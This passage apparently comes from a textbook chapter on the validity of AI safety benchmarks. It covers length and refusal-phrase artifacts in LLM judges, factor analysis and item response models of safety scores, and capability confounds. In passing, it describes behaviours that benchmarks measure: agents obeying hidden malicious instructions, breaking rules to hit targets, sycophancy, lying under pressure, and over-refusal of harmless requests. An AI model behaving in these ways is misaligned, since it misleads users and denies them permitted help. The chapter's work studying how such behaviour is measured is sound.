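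Surface features can also mislead people. When Gao had two annotators check 80 of the replies that had fooled the judges, they disagreed on five, and in two of these the refusal sentence had misled one of them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two chatbot answers to a medical question. Surface features (length, clarity and completeness) explained the choices slightly better than the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Completeness can be a virtue in a medical answer, and nobody had asked the clinicians which answer was safer. Still, evaluators cannot assume that human preferences are free of the artifact.

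### Comparing replies of equal length

A second test compares only replies of similar length to see whether the metrics still agree. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this for news summaries in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models summarized 200 science articles, and four judges picked the better summary in each pair. The longer summary won 74 percent of the decided comparisons. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until it was about a tenth as long as its article, and the longer one won only 57 percent. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

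The average length gap between winning and losing responses had shrunk from 13 or 14 words to about one, and one word is unlikely to affect a judge's choice. The remaining correlation probably reflects something that comes with the extra word, such as an additional fact.

Matching replies by length is harder for safety scores because the lengths of refusals and compliant replies hardly overlap. An evaluator who compares only replies of 80 to 120 words keeps the long refusals and the short compliant answers, which are the least typical of each kind. Forcing every reply to 100 words instead makes a model that would have given ten steps leave some out. HarmBench's 512-token limit avoids this only because it caps length without equalizing it.

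### Partial correlation

The third test leaves the replies alone and adjusts the statistics. A partial correlation predicts each metric from length and then correlates what is left over. For metrics x and y,

r(x, y, given length) = [r(x, y) − r(x, length) × r(y, length)] / √[(1 − r(x, length)²)(1 − r(y, length)²)]

Suppose two harmfulness scores correlate 0.6 across models, and each correlates 0.7 with average reply length. Controlling for length reduces the correlation between the scores to (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.22, so most of their apparent agreement disappears.

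The answer depends heavily on how closely the metrics follow length:

| Correlation of each metric with length | Partial correlation when the metrics correlate 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.11 |

With 20 models, the 95 percent interval around 0.22 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, which is too wide to tell whether any agreement remained.

Adjusting for length can also remove too little. Suppose apologetic tone produces all of the 0.6 correlation between the two metrics, with each metric correlating 0.775 with tone, and length correlates 0.8 with tone. Each metric then correlates 0.62 with length, and the partial correlation between the metrics after adjusting for length is 0.35. An evaluator might mistake that for agreement about harm, but it comes entirely from variation in tone that length doesn't capture.

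### An empty metric

The fourth test is to score the models on something no one would call a measure of harm, such as average word count or the share of replies that contain "sorry", and include it in the correlation matrix. In the example above, the old harmfulness score correlates 0.7 with word count but only 0.6 with the new score. By the usual standard of agreement with an accepted metric, word count would be the better harmfulness test. A team that reports 0.6 as evidence of validity therefore has to explain what its metric adds to a word count.

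*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) includes a small version of this check. Among 998 replies that a judge had classed as refusals, length had a correlation of 0.208 with a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave the judge two refusals for each prompt, one terse and one padded with empty text. Both scored 1, the safest score, so padding alone did not make a refusal seem harmful. The test could not show whether padding makes a reply seem safer, because the terse refusals already scored 1.

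Word count does carry some information about harm, however, since a reply with more harmful detail usually needs more words. An evaluator could instead correlate the harmfulness score with each model's average word count on harmless questions. Those replies contain no harmful detail, so a strong correlation would be harder to attribute to harmful content, though it could still arise if the models that write more also happen to comply with more harmful requests.

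### When length is part of the harm

Adjusting for length removes part of the construct if detail makes answers both longer and more harmful. Instructions for doing something dangerous need quantities, steps and warnings about what can go wrong, which a one-line answer seldom contains. Many rubrics therefore deliberately reward detail. StrongREJECT counts specificity as half of its quality rating, and the judge prompt in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) calls for higher harm scores when an answer gives concrete or step-by-step guidance. The same issue arises in work on general chatbots. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis which concluded that longer answers win comparisons mainly because they carry more information.

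An evaluator cannot tell from these correlations whether the metrics are biased by length, because two opposite situations produce the same numbers. In the first, the metrics are biased: each correlates 0.7 with length and 0.33 with harmful detail, and detail is unrelated to length. In the second, the metrics are good. Each correlates 0.775 with harmful detail and is not directly affected by length, but detailed replies tend to be long, so length correlates 0.9 with detail. In both situations, the metrics correlate 0.6 with each other and 0.7 with length, and their partial correlation controlling for length is 0.22. The partial correlation would be misleading in the second situation, where all the agreement between the metrics comes from harmful detail.

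Edits can separate the two cases, because an editor can change length and detail independently. Padding the replies would raise the biased scores and leave the good ones alone. The full design has four versions of each reply, as in this invented example with harmfulness scores from 0 to 1:

| Version of the reply | Judge that follows detail | Judge that follows length |
|---|---|---|
| Short, no usable detail | 0.10 | 0.10 |
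| Long, no usable detail | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Short, usable detail | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Long, usable detail | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Ordinary replies mostly resemble those in the first and last rows, where the two judges nearly agree, so a regression on ordinary replies includes few like those in the middle rows. An editor can produce as many of these as are needed for the test.

*Judging the Judges* did something similar for general quality, pairing complete answers with padded versions and with truncated ones. All five judges preferred complete answers to truncated ones at least 88 percent of the time, but all except Claude and GPT-4o also favored padding. For those three judges, a correlation between score and length would combine a justified preference for completeness with an unjustified preference for padding.

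Like length, an eager opening can make an empty reply look harmful, even when the reply is short. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted judges overrate replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them.

### What edits cannot settle

An edit may change more than the feature it targets. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) instructs a language model to expand a text by about half without adding facts, but allows further examples that restate existing points. An extra example could make a dangerous step easier to follow. Adding a fixed sentence avoids this risk but is less realistic, while rewriting a whole reply requires people to check that the harm has stayed the same, as Eiras and colleagues did.

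Whether a feature is an artifact depends on the construct, so editing replies cannot settle the question. A judge that scores a numbered list higher than a rambling paragraph with the same facts may be right if the construct is how much a reply would help someone cause harm, but it is biased if the construct is which forbidden facts the reply contains.

Editing replies shows how strongly a scorer reacts to a feature, but not how much of the agreement between two metrics comes from that feature, which also depends on how much the models differ in it. Suppose every reply in a test is harmful, and adding a refusal sentence at the start changes 20 percent of a judge's verdicts. If the share of replies that open with such a sentence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models, tone alone gives the models' scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores have a total standard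 deviation of 10 points, tone accounts for 4 percent of their variance and would raise the correlation between two judges with the same weakness by only about 0.04. If the models differed four times as much in this habit, tone would account for 64 percent of the variance. An evaluator therefore needs to test the judge and also count how often each model opens a harmful reply with a refusal sentence.

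The effect may also vary with the model being judged. GPT-4o-mini changed 39 percent of its verdicts on Vicuna's replies after the refusal sentence, but only 8 percent on those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The same habit would therefore hide more harm in one model than in another. Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that this changed the ranking of their four models, because the unsafe rates were already too close to rank reliably.

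A judge can ignore style and still judge safety poorly. For example, one that calls every reply safe would pass every padding and apology test. Evaluators therefore also need edits that should change the verdict, such as deleting a quantity the instructions can't work without.

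## How many dimensions safety benchmarks contain

A safety benchmark usually averages verdicts on hundreds of different prompts into one score. Even if every verdict is correct, the score measures a single attribute only if the same attribute drives the replies to all the prompts. If the score mixes several attributes, two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a new metric can correlate with the score through any one of those attributes. Researchers can use item response theory and factor analysis to look for such mixtures in the pattern of passes and failures.

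### Item response models and factor analysis

The item response model described earlier gave each language model a latent trait θ and each item a difficulty b. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the item separates models with high and low θ:

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The table shows the chance of passing three invented items.

| Item | a | b | Model with θ = −1 | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 1 |
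|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Sharp and hard | 2 | 1 | 2% | 12% | 50% |

Software estimates θ, a and b by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, usually on a scale where θ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The statistical model assumes that θ is the only thing the items have in common. Among AI models with the same θ, those that pass one item should therefore be no more likely than the rest to pass another. If they are more likely, the items share something else, and the researcher can add a second trait to the statistical model.

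Factor analysis does something similar with whole scores. If one factor explains why several benchmarks correlate, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The share of variance that the factor explains is the average squared loading, here 65 percent. With only three benchmarks, one factor can usually reproduce the correlations exactly, so testing whether one factor is enough requires at least four. If four benchmarks formed two pairs, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between the pairs, one factor would fit badly and a second would be needed. The researcher would have to interpret that second factor, because the calculation does not show whether it is an attribute of the models or an artifact of the scoring.

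### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest analysis of this kind. It reports results for 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The analysis of structure uses only the 134 models that had a valid score on every item the team kept. The team fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every language model one value of θ per benchmark, and then ran a factor analysis on those eight values.

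One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. For comparison, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance in ten capability benchmarks across 156 models.

The team named its three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful, loaded negatively on the same factor and correlated between −0.67 and −0.77 with the other two. This fits the suspicion that the direction of scoring produced part of the ΔAUC between refusal and over-refusal, since a factor analysis can give a reversed benchmark a negative loading.

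The size of the trade-off between safety and over-refusal depends on the test. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.099) between violations and over-refusal in 72 models. Most of those models rarely refused harmless instructions.

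The evidence for more than one factor is much better than the evidence for exactly three. One common fit index passed its conventional threshold only with three factors, but another never reached a close fit. One version of parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, retained three factors and another retained two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the individual items and tested them on language models left out of the fitting. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of those language models' answers by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. A criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored two dimensions. The team therefore treats "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

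Smaller samples can make even the first factor doubtful. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, compared 18 models across benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained no factors when it used ranks instead of scores, and the audit does not infer a latent safety factor.

### Factors that coincide with scorers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each benchmark with the judge that its builders prescribed. Sorting the benchmarks by factor also sorts them by type of scorer:

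| Factor | Benchmark | What the study lists it as testing | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Harm refusal | Language-model judge |
| Refusal strictness | OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language-model judge |
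| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | BLEURT-20, a text-similarity model |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

The two benchmarks on the "contextual harm" factor are the only two scored by string matching, so the factor may reflect what string matching detects, such as how often a model uses stock refusal phrases. The pairing could also be a coincidence. If eight benchmarks were sorted at random into groups of four, two and two, the two string-matched benchmarks would form their own group one time in 14.

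The content of the benchmarks makes the scorer explanation more plausible. The study lists AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench as tests of harm refusal, but AdvBench falls on a different factor from the other two. Do-Not-Answer, also listed under harm refusal, shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. That factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). There is no obvious reason why refusing harmful requests would correlate with truthfulness on one benchmark but not on three others.

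The name "contextual harm" is doubtful for Health-ORSC too. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds its main set from 31,920 harmless health questions that models might wrongly refuse, and it counts refusals by keyword. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 200 items from the benchmark but did not say whether these were the harmless questions or the harmful ones they were derived from, or whether a refusal counted as a pass. If the questions were harmless and refusals counted as passes, the correlation of 0.58 with AdvBench could simply mean that both scores count refusal phrases.

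The paper does not test this explanation. Its robustness checks change the statistical method but keep the same scores, so none of them would remove a scoring artifact. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends factor analysis of items to find artifacts of format, but factor analysis can't separate an artifact from a trait when every benchmark has only one scorer. Rescoring AdvBench with HarmBench's judge could separate them. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the third factor would be largely a product of string matching. The rescoring would take about 70,000 judgments, one for each of the 134 models on each of AdvBench's 520 items.

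Some results are less vulnerable to this problem. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench use different judges and still agree closely, although both judges are language models and could share errors. The contextual harm and refusal factors correlate at 0.65, so the third factor must reflect more than string matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names summaries of the loading patterns. In a blog post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they write that they "eyeballed" those patterns carefully and that the names need more validation.

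### The HarmBench audit

The August analysis began by giving each benchmark a single θ. In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single θ is justified for HarmBench. They used published results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that scores HarmBench with two language-model judges. They counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score, and the models passed 67 percent of the items. They had also planned to analyze three other datasets, but the models passed 92 to 94 percent of the items in those, which left too little variation to analyze.

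This analysis used HarmBench's three kinds of item: 199 plain harmful requests ("standard"), 99 requests set in a longer scenario ("contextual") and 100 requests for copyrighted text. The team hid 20 percent of the results, fitted several models to the rest and used them to predict the hidden ones. It measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model assigned to the actual result. Predicting a 67 percent chance of passing for every item would give a log-loss of about 0.63.

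| Model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 1 | 0.330 |
| Difficulty and discrimination | 1 | 0.470 |
| The same, plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright traits | 3 | 0.258 |
| One trait for each of seven harm topics | 7 | 0.255 |

The best one-dimensional model gave the true result a typical probability of about 72 percent, compared with about 77 percent for the three-dimensional model (geometric means, e^−0.322 and e^−0.258). The three-dimensional model did better in all five random splits, and it has fewer parameters (1,039 against 1,275), so extra flexibility does not explain its advantage.

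The 0.470 is odd because a model with difficulty and discrimination includes the difficulty-only model as a special case, so it should fit the training data at least as well. The published fit statistics imply that it fit much worse, which suggests that the software failed to find a good solution. This does not affect the comparison between 0.322 and 0.258, or the comparison of difficulty-only models, where using three dimensions reduced the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

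The earlier poor fit of the one-dimensional model with discrimination matters more for the follow-up without copyright items, which used that kind of model again. It scored 0.293, while a model with separate standard and contextual traits scored 0.278 (lower is better). The two-dimensional model again did better in every split, but the gain is only 0.015. A difficulty-only comparison on the same items would be a useful check.

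Much of the evidence against a single dimension comes from the copyright items. The copyright trait correlated at 0.451 with the standard trait and 0.603 with the contextual trait, while those two correlated at 0.785 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items depend mostly on what a model memorized in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, so it can pass without having a tendency to refuse. Standard and contextual items differ in how the request is presented, which could be a difference of method in Campbell and Fiske's terms. Stewart and colleagues do not claim that these two traits are distinct constructs.

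The same two judges scored every item, so differences in scorers between benchmarks can't explain this result, though they could explain the August factors. The judges might still score copyright replies differently from other replies.

### Items that work differently for different developers

The audit also tested for differential item functioning, where models with the same θ have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying requirement, measurement invariance, which means that answers should not depend on group membership once the trait is fixed. Without it, a difference between two groups' scores may come from the test rather than the trait.

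Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared the developers' odds of passing each item within each band. Suppose 6 of the 8 OpenAI models in one band pass an item and 1 of the 4 Anthropic models does. The odds are 6 to 2 and 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is (6 × 3)/(2 × 1) = 9. If 3 of the 4 Anthropic models had passed, the ratio would be 1, meaning no difference. The researchers then combined the bands into one ratio per item. To set a strict cutoff, they simulated 5,000 datasets with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each.

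Thirteen of the 398 items exceeded the cutoff when the team matched models on one overall θ, but only one did when the team matched them separately on the standard, contextual and copyright traits.

Mixing several traits in one score can produce such flags even when each item works the same way for all models. Suppose one developer's models refuse dangerous requests more often, another's are better at withholding copyrighted text, and their overall scores are equal. Models matched on the overall score would then differ on both kinds of items. Matching them on each trait separately would remove the difference.

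The fall from 13 to 1 overstates how much of the difference disappeared. With a looser cutoff, which about 5 percent of items (20 of 398) should exceed by chance, the number of flagged items fell only from 94 to 50. Both of these counts may be inflated because models from the same developer share training methods and are not independent. The narrower estimates of ability can have the opposite effect. Stewart and colleagues point out that these estimates come from the same items under test and can absorb real differences between developers.

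A comparison of closed and open models flagged no items at the strict cutoff, even though closed models passed 78 percent of items and open models passed 51 percent. Differential item functioning is a difference between groups on particular items after matching, so a large gap in average scores does not imply it.

### Assuming one safety ability

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (June 2026) assumed that each benchmark measures a single dimension. They fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks and called θ a model's "latent safety ability". Their HarmBench scores came from HELM Safety, which the October audit also used.

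They concluded that the statistical model's assumptions appear reasonable, because θ ranked language models almost exactly as the raw scores did (correlations of 0.97 to 1.00) and the predicted pass rate of each item was close to the observed one. Neither result is evidence that the items measure a single trait. The statistical model gives each item its own difficulty, so it can match the pass rates even if the items measure unrelated things. And θ is close to a weighted count of passes, so it will usually track the raw score.

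WMDP-Bio, one of the six benchmarks, asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and the study counts a correct answer as unsafe. A model that knows little biology therefore has high "safety ability" without refusing anything. Spagliardi and colleagues concede that safety may not be one trait and suggest multidimensional models for future work.

### What shortened tests inherit

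The June and August studies both used item response models to shorten benchmarks. An item's information about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is highest for sharp items that the model has about an even chance of passing. For a model with θ = 0, the sharp item in the first table provides 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit and the blunt one 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06, so one sharp item provides as much information as 16 blunt ones. An adaptive test gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of θ from the result and repeats the process.

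A small fraction of a benchmark's prompts can be enough to rank models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six adaptively chosen prompts per model to rank new models much as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.91. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the rankings of three benchmarks with about ten items each, at correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection varies, and on HarmBench the June study found that random items did just as well.

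In both studies, a short test succeeds if it reproduces the full score, so the bound on correlations through a third variable applies here too. If a short test correlates 0.95 with the full benchmark and the full benchmark correlates 0.5 with harmfulness, the short test's correlation with harmfulness lies between 0.20 and 0.75, and 0.475 is the natural guess. The 0.95 correlation is no evidence that the short test tracks harmfulness better than the full benchmark does. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of its textbook, gives the example of a coding benchmark copied from a tutorial site. Its rankings may be very stable, but if the top models trained on that site, making the score more precise only measures memorization more precisely.

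Selecting items for high discrimination can also make a scoring artifact worse. Suppose a phrase-matching scorer separates models mainly by how often they apologize. The items that discriminate best will then be those where the score depends on whether the model apologizes, and they will make up a larger share of the short test than of the full one.

Recovery is weak evidence of a score's worth, as results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues illustrate. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and 25 adaptive items recovered the resulting ranking at 0.79. After they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three pointed the same way, recovery rose to 0.96, the best of any combination they tried. But the reversed version gives models credit for refusing harmless requests. The new average is a coherent measure of strictness, and maximizing it would produce a model that refuses everything.

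Short tests are better suited to detecting whether a model has changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a commercial endpoint's answers with those it gave two months earlier and found different results on 33.6 percent of TruthfulQA items, when they expected 2.0 percent from chance variation. An evaluator can conclude that something changed without knowing what TruthfulQA measures.

### Safety as a composite

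Defenders of a single safety score can object that all these tests assume the wrong kind of construct. Since the 1950s, doctors have assessed newborns with the Apgar score, which gives 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color. The total would be useful even if the signs were uncorrelated, because each one matters to the baby's condition. Safety might be similar. A model should neither help with weapons nor leak private data, whether or not one disposition controls both.

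Measurement theorists call a construct reflective if it causes the scores, as a fever raises the readings of several thermometers, and formative if it is composed of the scores. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) describes a formative construct as a weighted sum whose meaning depends on its parts. Low correlations between the parts are therefore not a defect, and high ones may mean that some parts are redundant. Removing a part because it correlates poorly with the others would change the construct.

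I think the objection is correct within limits, and that a composite still has several uses. A company can use one to track whether its models are improving on an agreed list of behaviors. A buyer can use one to screen out models that do badly on most of the list. A regulator willing to defend the weights can use one to rank models. Stewart and colleagues also accept that a composite can rank models by overall safety and that this is sometimes enough.

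A model with a higher total score is not necessarily safer in any particular respect. On the audit's 398 items, a model that complied with all 56 requests about chemical and biological harm and passed everything else would score 86 percent. A model that failed only the 100 copyright items would score 75 percent. The first would look safer because the audit has more items on copyright. Sühr and colleagues describe the same problem in MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. These weights result from the number of items in each category, whereas the weights in an Apgar score are deliberate. A composite safety score needs weights that someone has chosen and justified, and probably minimum standards for the most dangerous categories, so that good behavior elsewhere cannot make up for a failure there.

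Builders who defend a score as a composite can no longer cite agreement among its parts as a sign of validity, or describe it as a latent ability. On Borsboom's definition, it would not measure an attribute at all. They also should not shorten the benchmark by picking the most discriminating items, since that favors whichever part separates models most sharply. Six prompts can sample only a few of the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench 2024, however well they reproduce its ranking of models.

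## General capability and small model samples as rival explanations

Two safety metrics can rank models similarly because both depend on general capability, the broad skill that helps a model with knowledge, reasoning and language tasks. A test of moral judgment and a test of common misconceptions both require a model to understand the question and know some facts. A more capable model will usually do better on both, even if its developer did nothing to make it safer. If each test correlates 0.8 with capability and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.64 with each other. Models differ so much in capability that it is a plausible explanation for agreement between almost any two metrics.

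### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. Their title is their name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. They computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. It captured 71 percent of the variance among 26 chat models, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
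3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities score and each safety score, after orienting the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions that give enough information to answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
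| Resistance to three jailbreak attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| WMDP (lack of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks inadvertently capture capability. If ETHICS and TruthfulQA are run on the same models, the bound on correlations through a third variable, here capability, means they must correlate at least 0.33 with each other. They would correlate 0.67 if capability were all they shared. Someone building a new measure of ethics could report that 0.67 as convergent evidence for it.

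A safety metric's formula can make it depend on capability. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, correlated 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. It is the sum of a calibration error and p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, while another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. A metric that measures only calibration error correlated just 0.20 with accuracy.

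Ren and colleagues consider WMDP largely safe from safetywashing because developers can't improve their WMDP scores by building more capable models. Their point about incentives is sound, but WMDP still ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a capability test, so its discriminant validity is poor.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety well either, as the team acknowledges. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data for nine of the benchmarks with weaker links to capability and found that many barely correlated with one another. The exception was the three jailbreak tests, which clearly agreed, but all three use harmful requests from HarmBench, so they share a method as well as a trait. Desai and colleagues also found low agreement among benchmarks within several of their safety concepts, in contrast to their capability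 concepts.

These correlations describe the models that developers had released by 2024. If developers gave their most capable models the most safety training, a safety score would rise with capability even if capability had no effect on it. This can't fully explain TruthfulQA's correlation with capability, because the correlation was still 0.70 across base models, which had not been fine-tuned for chat.

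Later benchmarks have tried to measure safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models state falsehoods under pressure, separately from whether they know the facts. Across 27 models, training compute correlated 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. In contrast, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models generally acted more safely. It excludes tasks that the agent failed to execute, so a model doesn't appear safe just because it couldn't do the task.

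### Adjusting for capability

An evaluator can use partial correlation, as with response length, to check whether two safety metrics agree among models of similar capability, but the result depends on how well the evaluator measures capability. Suppose two safety scores each correlate 0.7 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so they correlate 0.49 with each other. Adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would reduce that correlation to zero. If only 80 percent of the measure's variance reflects true capability, a correlation of 0.16 remains, and if only half does, 0.32 remains. The evaluator could mistake either remaining correlation for agreement about safety.

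*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In simulated data for 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation (−0.02), but controlling for people's noisy ratings of the heat left a correlation of 0.33, which was still statistically significant. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false association appeared 92 percent of the time. Collecting more data makes the error more likely, because even a small leftover correlation can be statistically significant in a large sample.

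Adjusting for capability, like adjusting for length, can remove part of the construct. Recognizing that an agent's plan is dangerous takes knowledge and reasoning, so a test of risk recognition should correlate with capability. A metric of resistance to attack would also correlate with capability if developers had trained their strongest models most thoroughly against attacks.

The choice of capability measure also matters. Kearns (2026) found in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factors researchers extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. An evaluator who adjusts for such a factor may therefore be comparing models of equal size instead of equal ability. The form of the adjustment can also change the conclusion. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated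 how the differences between two models relate to how often they fail together. The partial correlation was −0.077 with capability entered as a linear effect, with an interval that included zero, but −0.148 with capability entered as ranks, with an interval that excluded zero.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues ran into several of these difficulties in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, their July 2026 audit of four safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools). R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded behavior is unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. The team asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one of these scores in place of another. They ran the benchmarks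 with their official code and scorers on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Only five models have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful correlation.

The team first checked what score a model could get on R-Judge without reading the records. R-Judge's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

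F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1. Its precision equals π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, which makes π = 0.527 and F1 = 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

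For example, a hypothetical model that catches 40 percent of the unsafe records and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones has a precision of 0.90 but an F1 of only 0.55. The unsafe records it misses lower its F1 much more than its few false alarms do, and the safe records it gets right don't directly raise it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model gets right. It is 0.675 for this model and 0.5 for the constant answer.

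The choice of metric also affects how much R-Judge seems to depend on capability. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated 0.76 with F1 and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe.

The constant-answer check takes almost no effort and applies to any metric. For instance, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests.

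### A trade-off that disappeared

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. The first value suggested that models good at recognizing harmless behavior were worse at refusing harmful tasks, but seven unrelated pairs of scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The value of +0.02 is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

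The benchmarks nevertheless ranked these 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) and the worst R-Judge specificity (0.04). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score high partly because it can't do the tasks.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement between benchmarks on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They compared rankings from AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10 across the 11 models with complete results. Four random rankings would give an average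 W of 0.25, so the agreement was no better than chance.

This result is weak evidence about InjecAgent, where 10 of the 11 models had an attack success rate of zero. Because the benchmarks test different behaviors, low agreement between them isn't evidence that they are flawed, but a developer can't substitute one for another.

### Why a correlation of 0.72 is only convergent evidence

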